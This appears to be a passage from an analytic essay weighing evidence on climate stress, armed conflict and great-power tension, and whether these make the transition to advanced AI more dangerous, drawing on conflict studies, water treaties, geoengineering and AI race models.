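| Buhaug and colleagues (2014) | Civil conflict | 3.5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Burke and colleagues (2015) | Between groups, from riots to civil war | 11.3% (heat) |
| *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024) | Between groups | about 2.5% |
| *The impacts of climate variability on conflict risk in conflict-prone regions worldwide* | Armed conflict in conflict-prone countries | 0.81% (heat) |

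The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different kinds of conflict and different climate measures. Even so, the figure of 11 per cent probably overstates the average effect by a large factor.

An average can also hide large effects in a few places. Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, tested 66 features of places, such as their wealth and form of government, to see which made drought more dangerous. He repeated the test across eight world regions, three types of conflict and several sizes of map square. Only a place's existing risk of conflict had a consistent effect throughout. Drought mostly makes bad situations worse, and Michelini concludes that its overall role is limited. This weakens the argument that climate stress is a risk factor for the transition to advanced AI, because the countries that build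 the most powerful systems already have a very low risk of civil war.

### What the experts agree on

*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) sought common ground between the two sides of this dispute. The study interviewed 11 leading experts, including Burke and Buhaug, for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. Influencing the risk of war is much less than causing a war, and "climate" here included natural droughts and El Niño as well as warming.

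The experts ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of fighting highest among 16 causes of conflict, and climate near the bottom. They were less certain about climate than about any other cause. On average, they thought that climate had substantially raised the risk in about 5 per cent of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13 per cent in a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation and 26 per cent in one 4°C warmer, if societies otherwise stayed as they are. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

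These numbers are judgements, and eleven people who know the same literature can share its mistakes. But the experts had publicly disagreed for years, so their agreement that other causes matter far more than climate deserves considerable weight. Warming during an early AI transition would be closer to the present level than to 2°C, let alone 4°C.

A more recent review for the European Commission, the Joint Research Centre's *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), reaches similar conclusions. Nina von Uexkull and Halvard Buhaug, who wrote it, both belonged to the group of 11. They find more consistent evidence that climate shocks worsen existing conflicts than that they start new ones, and think the shocks matter more for local clashes than for major wars. They also find little evidence that climate migration leads to conflict, except between herders and farmers in regions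 such as the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

### Drought and the Syrian war

Syria's civil war is the best-known war that people have blamed on climate change. Between 2007 and 2010 the country had its worst drought on record. Harvests failed in the north-east, many farming families moved to the cities, and in March 2011 protests broke out. *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (Kelley et al., 2015) argued that human-caused warming had made the drought more severe, and that the drought had contributed to the unrest.

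Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, tried to put a number on this claim. They wanted to know how much extra risk someone in 2000 should have expected if they had known the drought was coming. Their formula adds the natural part of the drought to the part that people caused:

Risk with drought ÷ risk without drought = 1 + (b × natural part) + (b × human-caused part)

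Here b is the proportional increase in conflict risk for each standard deviation that rainfall is below normal. Its assumed value, 3.54 per cent, comes from worldwide averages. Winter rainfall in Syria was 2.48 standard deviations below normal, and Kelley and co-authors attributed 1.08 of those to climate change. The natural part of the drought therefore raised the risk of conflict by about 4.9 per cent, and the human-caused part raised it by another 3.8 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty in both inputs, the human-caused increase could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.3 per cent. If Syria would otherwise have had a 10 per cent chance of war, climate change raised that chance to about 10.4 per cent.

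Hsiang and Burke find some of the strongest links between climate and conflict, but even they conclude that climate change was probably not responsible for most of the risk. Their estimate could be too low because it leaves out the unusual heat of those years, which their other work suggests is more dangerous than drought. It could also be too high because it assumes that Syria reacted like an average country and relies on the disputed worldwide averages. With the newer average of about 2.5 per cent, the human-caused part would add only 2.7 per cent.

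Critics doubt that the drought had much to do with the uprising. *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (Selby et al., 2017) argues that far fewer people moved because of the drought than the often-repeated figure of 1.5 million. It also notes that the government cut subsidies for diesel and fertiliser just as the rains failed, which would have ruined many farmers even in a normal year. The Joint Research Centre finds little evidence that drought or displacement mattered for the protests, which were about political demands and followed uprisings elsewhere in the region. Syria differed from its neighbours in the brutality of the government's response, which turned a peaceful movement into a war.

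The critics are more convincing about the causes of the protests, but their evidence can't exclude an effect as small as the one that Hsiang and Burke calculate, because a change of a few per cent in the odds can't be seen in a single country's history. The Syrian case is therefore poor evidence that warming causes wars, but better evidence that a civil war can have effects far beyond the country's borders. Syrian refugees were the largest group seeking asylum in the European Union in 2015, and Russia and the United States sent forces to Syria to support opposing sides. In 2018, American aircraft killed a large number of Russian mercenaries there.

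### What carries over to wars between states

Civil wars can lead to disputes between states when neighbours arm the rebels or chase them across a border. In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (2008), Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz found that countries with civil wars were considerably more likely to get into military disputes with other countries, mostly over the civil war itself. Climate stress could cause disputes between states in this way even if no government fought over water or land. But the effect shrinks at each step. If a drought raises the chance of a civil war by 5 per cent, and one civil war in ten brings in a rival state, the drought adds very little to the risk of a wider war.

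Direct evidence is scarce because wars between states are rare. *Trends and Triggers Redux* (Devlin and Hendrix, 2014) compared rainfall with military disputes between pairs of countries. Disputes were more common between countries whose rainfall varied a lot over the long run, but less common in years when both countries were unusually dry. The first result fits the idea that an unreliable climate causes friction, while the second suggests that drought can leave governments too busy with problems at home to start disputes abroad. The Joint Research Centre has only low confidence that climate change will increase the risk of war between states.

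The probability of war is also different from the level of everyday hostility, and the two need separate evidence. Rivals can avoid war for decades while refusing to share data, allow weapons inspections or sign treaties. An agreement on AI could fail because of hostility that never comes close to war. Suppose, using invented figures, that two states have a 1 per cent chance of going to war in a given year and a 30 per cent chance of reaching an agreement. A shock that makes war a tenth more likely raises the chance of war by only 0.1 percentage points, while one that makes agreement a tenth less likely lowers the chance of agreement by three points. A shock too weak to cause a war might therefore still matter.

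### Shared rivers and the Indus treaty

States have usually managed shared rivers peacefully, although disputes over them are the most familiar scenario for a climate war. *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources* (Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, 2003) covers 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. About two thirds were cooperative, and none was a formal war over water. Governments signed about 150 water treaties in the same period. Violence occurred in only a few dozen cases, most of them between Israel and its neighbours.

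This record makes sense because an upstream state usually gains little by ruining a neighbour, and a downstream state cannot keep control of a river without occupying the land around it. Ethiopia had built, filled and opened its huge dam on the Blue Nile by September 2025 without a war, despite more than a decade of Egyptian warnings. The past may be an imperfect guide, however, because most of these treaties assume that river flows will stay much as they were when diplomats wrote them. Glacier melt and more erratic rain will make that assumption less reliable, particularly in Asia.

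The hardest recent test of a water treaty came between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones, including the Indus. Most of Pakistan's farming depends on this water. The treaty stayed in force through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near the town of Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers, which Pakistan denied, and suspended the treaty the next day. Pakistan warned that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. In May the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. They agreed to a ceasefire, but India kept the treaty suspended.

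A terrorist attack set off this crisis, and climate played at most a background part. India had asked to renegotiate the treaty in 2023 and 2024, citing population growth and its need for clean energy, including hydropower from the western rivers, among other reasons. 80,000 Hours mentions a suggestion that water scarcity could increase the risk of conflict in Kashmir, but is not sure it is right. The events of 2025 suggest that the influence can run the other way, with political conflict leading states to use water as a weapon.

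India lacks the reservoirs to stop the rivers from reaching Pakistan, but it can change the timing of the flow for a few days by emptying and refilling its dams. It can also withhold the river data that Pakistan uses to prepare for floods. Climate stress did not cause the treaty's suspension, but it could make the consequences more dangerous, because the suspension leaves Pakistan more vulnerable to bad weather. El Niño often weakens the Indian monsoon, so a dry year could now lead Pakistani politicians to blame India for shortages that would have happened anyway.

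The water dispute between China and India is less dramatic but involves a great power. In July 2025, China began building what would be the world's largest hydropower project on the Yarlung Tsangpo river in Tibet, which flows into India as the Brahmaputra. The two countries have no treaty for sharing the river's water. Indian officials worry about sudden floods and Chinese control over the dry-season flow. The dispute comes partly from efforts to replace coal, so it results more from the response to climate change than from climate stress.

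### The Arctic and fisheries

Warming has a more direct effect in the Arctic, where shrinking sea ice opens shipping routes and makes minerals easier to reach. These routes still carry little trade. Ships moved about 38 million tonnes of cargo along Russia's northern coast in 2024, most of it Russian oil, gas and ore, compared with more than a billion tonnes through the Suez Canal in a normal year. Most of the oil and gas that geologists expect to find in the Arctic lies in waters that clearly belong to a particular state, which leaves less to fight over. Norway and Russia settled a forty-year dispute over their sea border in 2010, while the ice was melting.

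Cooperation in the Arctic later broke down because of events elsewhere. In March 2022, the other seven members of the Arctic Council stopped working with Russia after it invaded Ukraine. In January 2026, President Trump threatened several European allies with tariffs over his demand that the United States acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. The main reason he gave for the demand was defence against Russia and China. Less ice makes Greenland somewhat more valuable, but it doesn't explain why an American president would pressure an ally to hand over territory.

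Fish are a clearer example of how a changing climate can cause friction, because stocks move as the sea warms but catch limits are usually not adjusted to match. In *Timing and magnitude of climate-driven range shifts in transboundary fish stocks challenge their management* (2022), Palacios-Abrantes and co-authors projected that 23 per cent of fish stocks shared between countries would shift by 2030. From about 2007, large numbers of mackerel moved into the waters of Iceland and the Faroe Islands, which then set themselves much higher quotas. The European Union and Norway objected, and in 2013 the EU restricted fish imports from the Faroes. The dispute never came close to war, but for more than fifteen years the countries could not agree on how to divide the catch. Warming probably contributed to the dispute, though the growth of the mackerel population did too.

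Fishing disputes can also draw in great powers through their alliances. In 2012, a Philippine attempt to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, led to a standoff that left China in control of the shoal. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, so a fatal collision there could draw it into a crisis. So far, overfishing has depleted these waters much more than warming has, and China's claim to most of the sea long predates either problem. States can sometimes act early to prevent such disputes. Before melting ice could make commercial fishing possible in the central Arctic Ocean, the United States, Russia and China joined an agreement that bans it there for at least sixteen years from 2021.

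### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny droplets that spread around the world. Volcanoes do the same thing, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or so. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so a programme would have to keep replacing them. It would lower temperatures without removing any carbon dioxide.

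Cutting emissions works only if many countries do it, but one country could cool the world by injecting aerosols into the stratosphere. Smith and Wagner estimated in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (2018) that a gradual programme would cost about 2.25 billion dollars a year on average. That is around a quarter of one per cent of American military spending, and dozens of governments could afford it. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem, because the state that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone else. After a deadly summer, a hot country might want a lot of cooling while Russia might want none.

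Blame would be a constant source of conflict. Once a state had started solar geoengineering, its rivals could accuse it of causing any drought or flood, and nobody could quickly prove them wrong. 80,000 Hours notes that the technology could lead to disputes over induced droughts or rainfall, and that nobody can test its safety at full scale without using it. Some accusations could be true. *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall* (Haywood et al., 2013) found in models that putting particles into the stratosphere over only the northern hemisphere could cause drought in the Sahel.

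If a long solar geoengineering programme stopped, temperatures would rebound rapidly, so other states would have reason to fear both the programme and any war that might interrupt it. Parker and Irvine, in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), consider this rebound less likely than people often suppose. The droplets would linger for months, which would give other countries time to restart the flights, and any state that depended on the cooling would have a strong motive to keep spare aircraft. Their argument is reasonable if several capable states are cooperating, but weaker if those states are fighting each other.

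At the start of 2026, no government had begun to cool the planet through solar geoengineering or announced a plan to do so. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, countries had failed to agree even on a panel of experts to study the subject. Britain was funding small outdoor experiments, while an American-Israeli company, Stardust Solutions, had raised 60 million dollars to develop reflective particles. African environment ministers wanted an international agreement not to use the technology. The Joint Research Centre lists war over one state's solar geoengineering experiments among risks that are unlikely but would do great harm.

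No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads so high, so other countries would probably have several years' notice of a large programme. War over its effects is therefore very unlikely during an AI transition centred on 2028. An announcement could cause trouble much sooner, particularly if it followed a disaster and came from China or the United States. The harm would then be mistrust between the two countries when they might need to trust each other's promises about AI.

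### Climate and the disputes between the United States and China

The main disputes between the United States and China have little to do with the climate. The most dangerous one, over Taiwan, dates from the end of the Chinese civil war in 1949. China claims the self-governing island, and the United States arms it. A severe drought in 2021 led Taiwan to cut off water to many farmers while its computer chip factories kept running, but this changed neither side's position on who should rule the island.

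The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, largely to slow China's progress in military AI, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Neither country imposed its restrictions because of climate stress. The two also compete over nuclear weapons and military influence in the western Pacific. Fishing adds to the tension in the South China Sea, but the rival territorial claims there would remain even if the climate were stable.

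Climate policy has added one dispute between the United States and China. China dominates the production of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, and in 2024 the United States set a tariff of 100 per cent on Chinese electric cars. The US government was worried about jobs and dependence on a rival. Demand for these products comes partly from efforts to cut emissions, so the dispute could persist through a decade of mild weather. It should not count as evidence that droughts and storms worsen relations between the two countries.

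Hostility between states has also damaged climate cooperation, and this effect has been more visible than the effect of climate stress on hostility. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States along with several military contacts. The episode shows how quickly a dispute over one subject can stop negotiations on others.

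Climate stress is more likely to affect the United States and China through other countries than directly. A bad harvest in Brazil, for example, would leave China more dependent on American soybeans, which would give Washington a new way to put pressure on Beijing but also give both sides a reason to trade. A conflict in Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, or a clash with the Philippines could force the two governments to take sides. Ellison (2026), in *El Niño Will Supercharge Shocks Like the Iran War*, expects this El Niño to worsen the food and energy shocks of a war that it did not cause. Bad weather could similarly strain relations between the United States and China by worsening crises that began for other reasons.

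## From weaker institutions to greater danger from AI

Climate stress could weaken governments and strain diplomacy, but this would make AI more dangerous only if it led the people who decide how companies and armies develop AI to make worse decisions. Hardly anyone has studied this link directly. The closest research is on whether climate damage could stop societies from dealing with climate change itself.

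### Derailment risk as a parallel

In *Derailment risk*, Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023) define "work" as the resources that a society can devote to the environment, including money, labour, materials, time and attention. Societies use this work to cut emissions, adapt to damage and restore natural systems such as forests. Derailment happens when climate damage takes up so much of this work that too little remains to tackle its causes.

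Laybourn and colleagues' model includes four influences on the amount of work done to cut emissions. Climate damage reduces it directly, because heat makes people less productive and food crises tie up officials. Damage also changes political support, since voters who live through a flood may demand lower emissions or may care only about rebuilding. New clean technology makes action cheaper and more popular. Side effects of the transition away from fossil fuels, such as losses for banks that lent to coal companies, could help or hinder further action. Laybourn and colleagues found too little research to say whether damage raises or lowers political support on balance. Their model has no numbers, so it shows how derailment could happen but not how likely it is.

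One example is a collapse of the Atlantic currents (AMOC) in a world 2.5°C warmer. By one estimate, this would remove about half of the remaining land suitable for wheat and maize. Governments would have to put most of their effort into feeding people, at the expense of emissions policy.

A newer paper, *Manage derailment risks to avoid Hothouse Earth*, extends this idea. In *The worse climate change gets, the harder it becomes to stop it*, Dyke (2026) explains that he and his co-authors see two feedback loops. In one, people respond to climate damage by cutting emissions, which limits later damage. In the other, damage shrinks public budgets, leaving less money for cutting emissions, which leads to more damage. He sees signs of the harmful loop in vulnerable countries, where disasters make it harder to repay loans and get new ones. His other example is Spain's far-right party Vox, which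 gained support after the 2024 Valencia floods while blaming environmental policies for the damage. Vox also campaigns on immigration, so its rise is weak evidence that the floods themselves turned voters against climate policy.

The competition for limited resources is the part of this reasoning that applies best to AI. A drought that delays a clean energy programme by using up ministers' time and public money could delay an AI law in the same way.

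Climate damage can weaken climate policy and so lead to more climate damage, but this harmful loop does not extend to AI policy. Suppose, as an invented example, that each unit of climate damage weakens climate policy enough to cause another 0.3 units later. One initial unit then leads to a total of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on, or about 1.43 units. Weak AI regulation does not add to climate damage, except through emissions from data centres, so the harm to AI policy would not grow in this way. The helpful loop is mostly missing too, because voters may learn from a flood that emissions matter, but they learn nothing from it about AI.

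Supervising a few AI companies is also a much smaller task than replacing the world's energy system. It takes perhaps thousands of specialists and a few difficult political decisions, rather than trillions of dollars and several decades. A country too indebted to build new power stations could still afford good AI inspectors. But a bad year at the wrong point in the AI transition might do permanent harm, whereas climate policy can recover from one.

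Climate damage could make AI more dangerous by diverting officials' attention, reducing regulators' capacity, straining relations between rival states, and adding pressure to use AI as a remedy for the damage.

### Officials' limited attention

After a major hurricane, a president and senior ministers may spend weeks on relief while the legislature argues about emergency funding. An AI bill or a negotiation with a rival then has to wait, and companies go on releasing systems under the old rules. This competition for attention occurs at the top, where the same few people deal with both disasters and AI. Most officials don't face it, because different people organise disaster relief and test AI models.

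There is good evidence that competing news can change what a government does. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), studied the American response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. A disaster was less likely to receive American aid if it happened during the Olympic Games or another big news event, even though these events had nothing to do with how much help the victims needed. News of a flood could crowd out a warning about AI in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

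The harm depends on timing. If four disasters a year each took up a leader's attention for three weeks, an urgent question about AI would have a 23 per cent chance of arising while the leader was occupied (12 weeks out of 52), assuming it was equally likely to arise at any time. Most questions about AI can wait three weeks. A report that a laboratory had lost control of a system could not wait, but a leader who understood it would probably drop everything else. A less dramatic warning is more worrying, because it may go unread by anyone senior.

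Autumn 2026 offers a rough test of whether worry about climate crowds out worry about AI, because a record El Niño was developing while alarm about AI was growing. AI seems to have gained attention despite the weather. *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AI had raced to the front of the global conversation. Krugman (2026), in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*, describes how Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suddenly came round to Dario Amodei's call to slow AI down. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wanted regulation covering all the leading American developers. Even people who work on climate change were talking about AI. The climate futurist Steffen (2026) writes in *Is AI digital coal?* that colleagues kept asking him about the growing sense of crisis.

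Some commentators complained that climate change crowds out attention to AI, and others complained of the reverse. The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) discussed a drone in Ukraine that reportedly chose its own target and killed three civilians. The news got a few paragraphs in a few places, while by the writer's unscientific count there were 156 articles about hosepipe bans that weekend. Seven weeks later, Prideaux's *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE* (2026) described a gathering where some people were worried about friends caught in the floods in Nepal, while others crowded round a phone to discuss a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

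These are anecdotes, but they make it hard to believe that severe weather automatically pushes AI out of public debate. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a subject can get heavy news coverage while the minister responsible for it is busy with a flood. AI also produced a lot of alarming news that autumn, and concern might have risen even faster in a year with calmer weather. El Niño's worst effects on harvests and budgets were still to come in 2027, so that year will be a harder test of the attention channel.

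### The capacity to regulate AI

Disasters can leave a government with less money, less public trust and sometimes new leaders. As a result, an agency that oversees AI could lose the people, computers or legal powers it needs to check what companies tell it. Dangerous systems would then be more likely to reach the public without a competent outside test.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began with £100 million over two years, less than the biggest laboratories spend in a week. A 4 per cent fall in British output would cost the state around £50 billion a year, roughly a thousand times the institute's early annual budget, so closing the institute would do almost nothing to fill the gap. But a hiring freeze across all departments might still damage the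 institute, because AI specialists can easily find better-paid work.

AI regulators are already weak for reasons unrelated to climate. Chatham House reports that they mostly lack the computing power to test leading models independently, so they rely on voluntary access or on what developers report. The European Union set aside about a billion euros to implement and enforce its AI Act, while the largest data centre companies expected to invest 527 billion dollars in 2026. The tech industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than half in four years. Most of the gap between regulators and the industry would remain without climate stress, so only a small part of it can count towards climate's contribution to AI risk.

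Slower economic growth could matter more than smaller regulatory budgets. France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act because they feared for their competitiveness, and the EU has since shifted its priorities further from safety towards growth. If heat and drought left Europe poorer, its leaders would have another reason to put growth first. Large programmes, such as income support for people who lose work to AI, are also more likely to face budget cuts than small agencies.

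### Great-power tension and the race for AI

Tension between great powers could make AI more dangerous even without a war. Stephen Clare's 2022 model, which covers the United States, China, India and Russia, treats great-power conflict as a risk factor with three kinds of effect. Tension could block cooperation and speed up the development of dangerous technology. A war could directly cause an existential catastrophe. Its aftermath could leave humanity exposed to a second disaster or under the winner's permanent control.

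Clare estimates the existential risk from future weapons, including military AI, by multiplying three probabilities: that someone develops a transformative weapon, that a state uses it, and that its use causes an existential catastrophe. He thinks such a weapon is more likely than not to appear this century. He estimates that a great-power war raises the other two probabilities, from 5 to 30 per cent up to 30 to 70 per cent for use, and from 0.1 to 15 per cent up to 0.5 to 25 per cent for use leading to catastrophe.

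Clare estimates a 1 to 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe before 2100 across all the routes he could quantify, close to Ord's guess of one in sixty. He attributes more than 99 per cent of that risk to future weapons. He also estimates about a 35 per cent chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers in the same period. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives at most a 3 to 6 per cent chance of catastrophe per conflict. If climate stress made such a conflict one percentage point more likely, it would add at most 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points of existential risk. Clare warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. Several academics he consulted disliked the approach because it leaves out feedback between tension and technology.

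Climate stress adds to the danger from AI more by raising tension between states than by causing war, but Clare left tension out of his calculation because he was too unsure how it affects the danger. Leaders who expect a war are more willing to gamble on untested weapons, and hostile states find it harder to agree on limits. But tension may also speed up defensive technology, and countries that act independently are less likely to all make the same mistake.

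Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how hostility could lead developers to neglect safety. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI turns out well if it wins.
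- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team to finish first. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

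s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n

Risk of disaster = 1 − s = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

Take two teams, with µ at 1. If enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.75, the risk falls to 33 per cent. At 0.5, neither team has any reason to cut safety and the risk is zero. The other two versions of the model, in which teams know more about each other, are more dangerous:

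| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Information adds danger because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. AI developers in 2026 publish many test results, so the right-hand column may be the most realistic. Suppose that crises made worse by the climate raised enmity from 0.75 to 0.8. The risk would rise by about 4 percentage points if teams knew no one's capability, 1 point if they knew only their own and 2 points if they knew everyone's. A modest change in enmity could therefore matter if the race is already dangerous and the climate affects how rivals see each other.

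Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so these results are useful for reasoning about a race but not for forecasting one. The model also leaves out treaties and inspections. Its finding about information applies to knowledge of the teams' capabilities, so it is not evidence against letting rivals check each other's safety measures.

An experiment with more than 300 people partly supports the idea that racing spreads from one side to the other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants into pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support either of the two preregistered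 hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the limit was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically fragile. Both patterns need confirming, because the analysis was exploratory and people playing for small sums may not behave like heads of state. If the patterns are real, a disaster that hit only one of two rivals might be particularly dangerous, because that side could feel it had to catch up.

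Some researchers doubt that states have good reasons to race. If the race were a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever its rival did, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not one, because winning is worth less than people suppose and racing provokes the opponent into racing too. Leaders may still believe that racing is in their interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could come to tolerate a risk of losing control above 10 per cent if falling behind a rival seemed worse. That judgement depends heavily on how threatening the rival looks, and a crisis over food or water could make it look more threatening.

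### What cooperation between the United States and China could be lost

The United States and China have only a little cooperation on AI to lose. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) traces most of it to the last two years of Joe Biden's presidency. AI first came up at a summit between Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for a dialogue on AI. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that many dangers from AI cross borders.

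Relations between the United States and China on AI then became more distant. At a Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration and the United States refused. In its account of 2026, Chatham House describes talks on global AI governance as stalled. The American government prefers to protect its companies from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but it cannot force either country to do anything.

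American and Chinese scientists have kept closer ties than their governments have. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for verifying agreements may be especially suitable for joint work, because they reveal relatively little about how to build more powerful systems. A crisis could quickly end this joint research if either government began to treat foreign co-authors as spies.

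Hostile states sometimes cooperate on dangerous technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Later in the Cold War, the two sides jointly tested ways to verify nuclear agreements. Each cooperated because an accident by the other would have been a disaster for both, and the same could be true of AI.

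A stable climate would not have prevented the present deadlock, which has other causes, but climate stress could make a future agreement less likely. The chance of an agreement may have improved since the heads of several American AI companies began to favour slowing down. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after an AI crisis, once doing nothing has become too harmful. Governments would then have to agree quickly, and if the opportunity came in 2027, some of them would also be dealing with the effects of El Niño.

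### AI as a remedy for climate damage

A country that has lost harvests and homes may want powerful AI sooner, in the hope that it will invent better crops or cheap clean energy. Politicians could then approve systems before anyone had tested them properly, or refuse to slow development. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a version of this argument in October 2024, when he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

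The argument for hurrying to build superintelligent AI fails if the aim is to avoid existential catastrophe. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing one, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Hurrying therefore makes sense only if a year without superintelligent AI adds more than one percentage point of risk from other dangers. Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand over a century, or 0.001 percentage points a year. On these figures, waiting a year lowers the risk from AI by about a thousand times as much as it adds in direct risk from climate change. Both estimates are guesses, but waiting would still be better even if safety research lowered the risk a hundred times more slowly than McAleese supposes.

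Governments don't usually make decisions this way. A minister facing a famine will care more about people who may die this year than about a small change in the odds of extinction. Whether this makes AI more dangerous depends on what kind of AI the minister wants. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to around 38 million farmers, which helped them decide when to plant and posed no obvious danger to anyone else. Pressure for more tools like this could draw money away from riskier projects. The danger comes from general systems that can act on their own, particularly if an emergency becomes an excuse to skip safety tests.

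Emergencies can speed up a technology without removing its safeguards. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies developed vaccines in less than a year and still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. There is also little sign so far that climate damage is driving AI development, since profit and rivalry are motive enough. In autumn 2026, when El Niño was already causing serious harm, the prominent new call from industry leaders was to slow AI down. A desperate country in a much worse climate could plausibly rush AI development, but this possibility adds little to the case that climate stress will make AI more dangerous in the next few years.

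### Climate harm and frontier AI are in different places

The most serious objection to the third premise, that climate stress damages the institutions that matter for AI, is that climate damage is worst in poor, hot countries, while the most powerful AI comes from the United States and China. Chatham House reports that these two countries spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It cites $110 billion of private investment in the United States and a forecast of $98 billion for China in 2025. A drought could ruin the government of Somalia or Honduras without changing what a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing does. Many developing countries want access to AI more than strict rules for it, and a treaty to limit the most dangerous systems could start with a handful of countries.

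Climate harm spreads through world prices, but in the United States and China it would mostly mean more expensive food. Even if higher food prices led an American governing party to lose a close election, the new government could be either stricter or more careless about AI. An effect equally likely to help or harm makes the future less predictable, but not more dangerous on average.

A stronger reply is that bad weather could worsen a crisis in an allied country, such as Pakistan or the Philippines, and that the crisis could set the United States and China against each other and stop their talks on AI. This could happen even if climate stress weakened neither great power at home, but it would take a rare sequence of events, and most weather disasters never lead to a crisis between great powers. The allies that supply advanced chips or the machines to make them, such as Taiwan, Japan and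 the Netherlands, matter most for building AI and are rich enough to cope with most disasters.

The United States and China also have disasters. In 2024, the United States had 27 weather disasters that each cost at least $1 billion, for a total of about $183 billion, or roughly 0.6 per cent of national output. In August 2022, drought cut hydropower in China's Sichuan province so badly that many factories had to close for days. These were large local shocks, but neither central government lost its ability to make policy.

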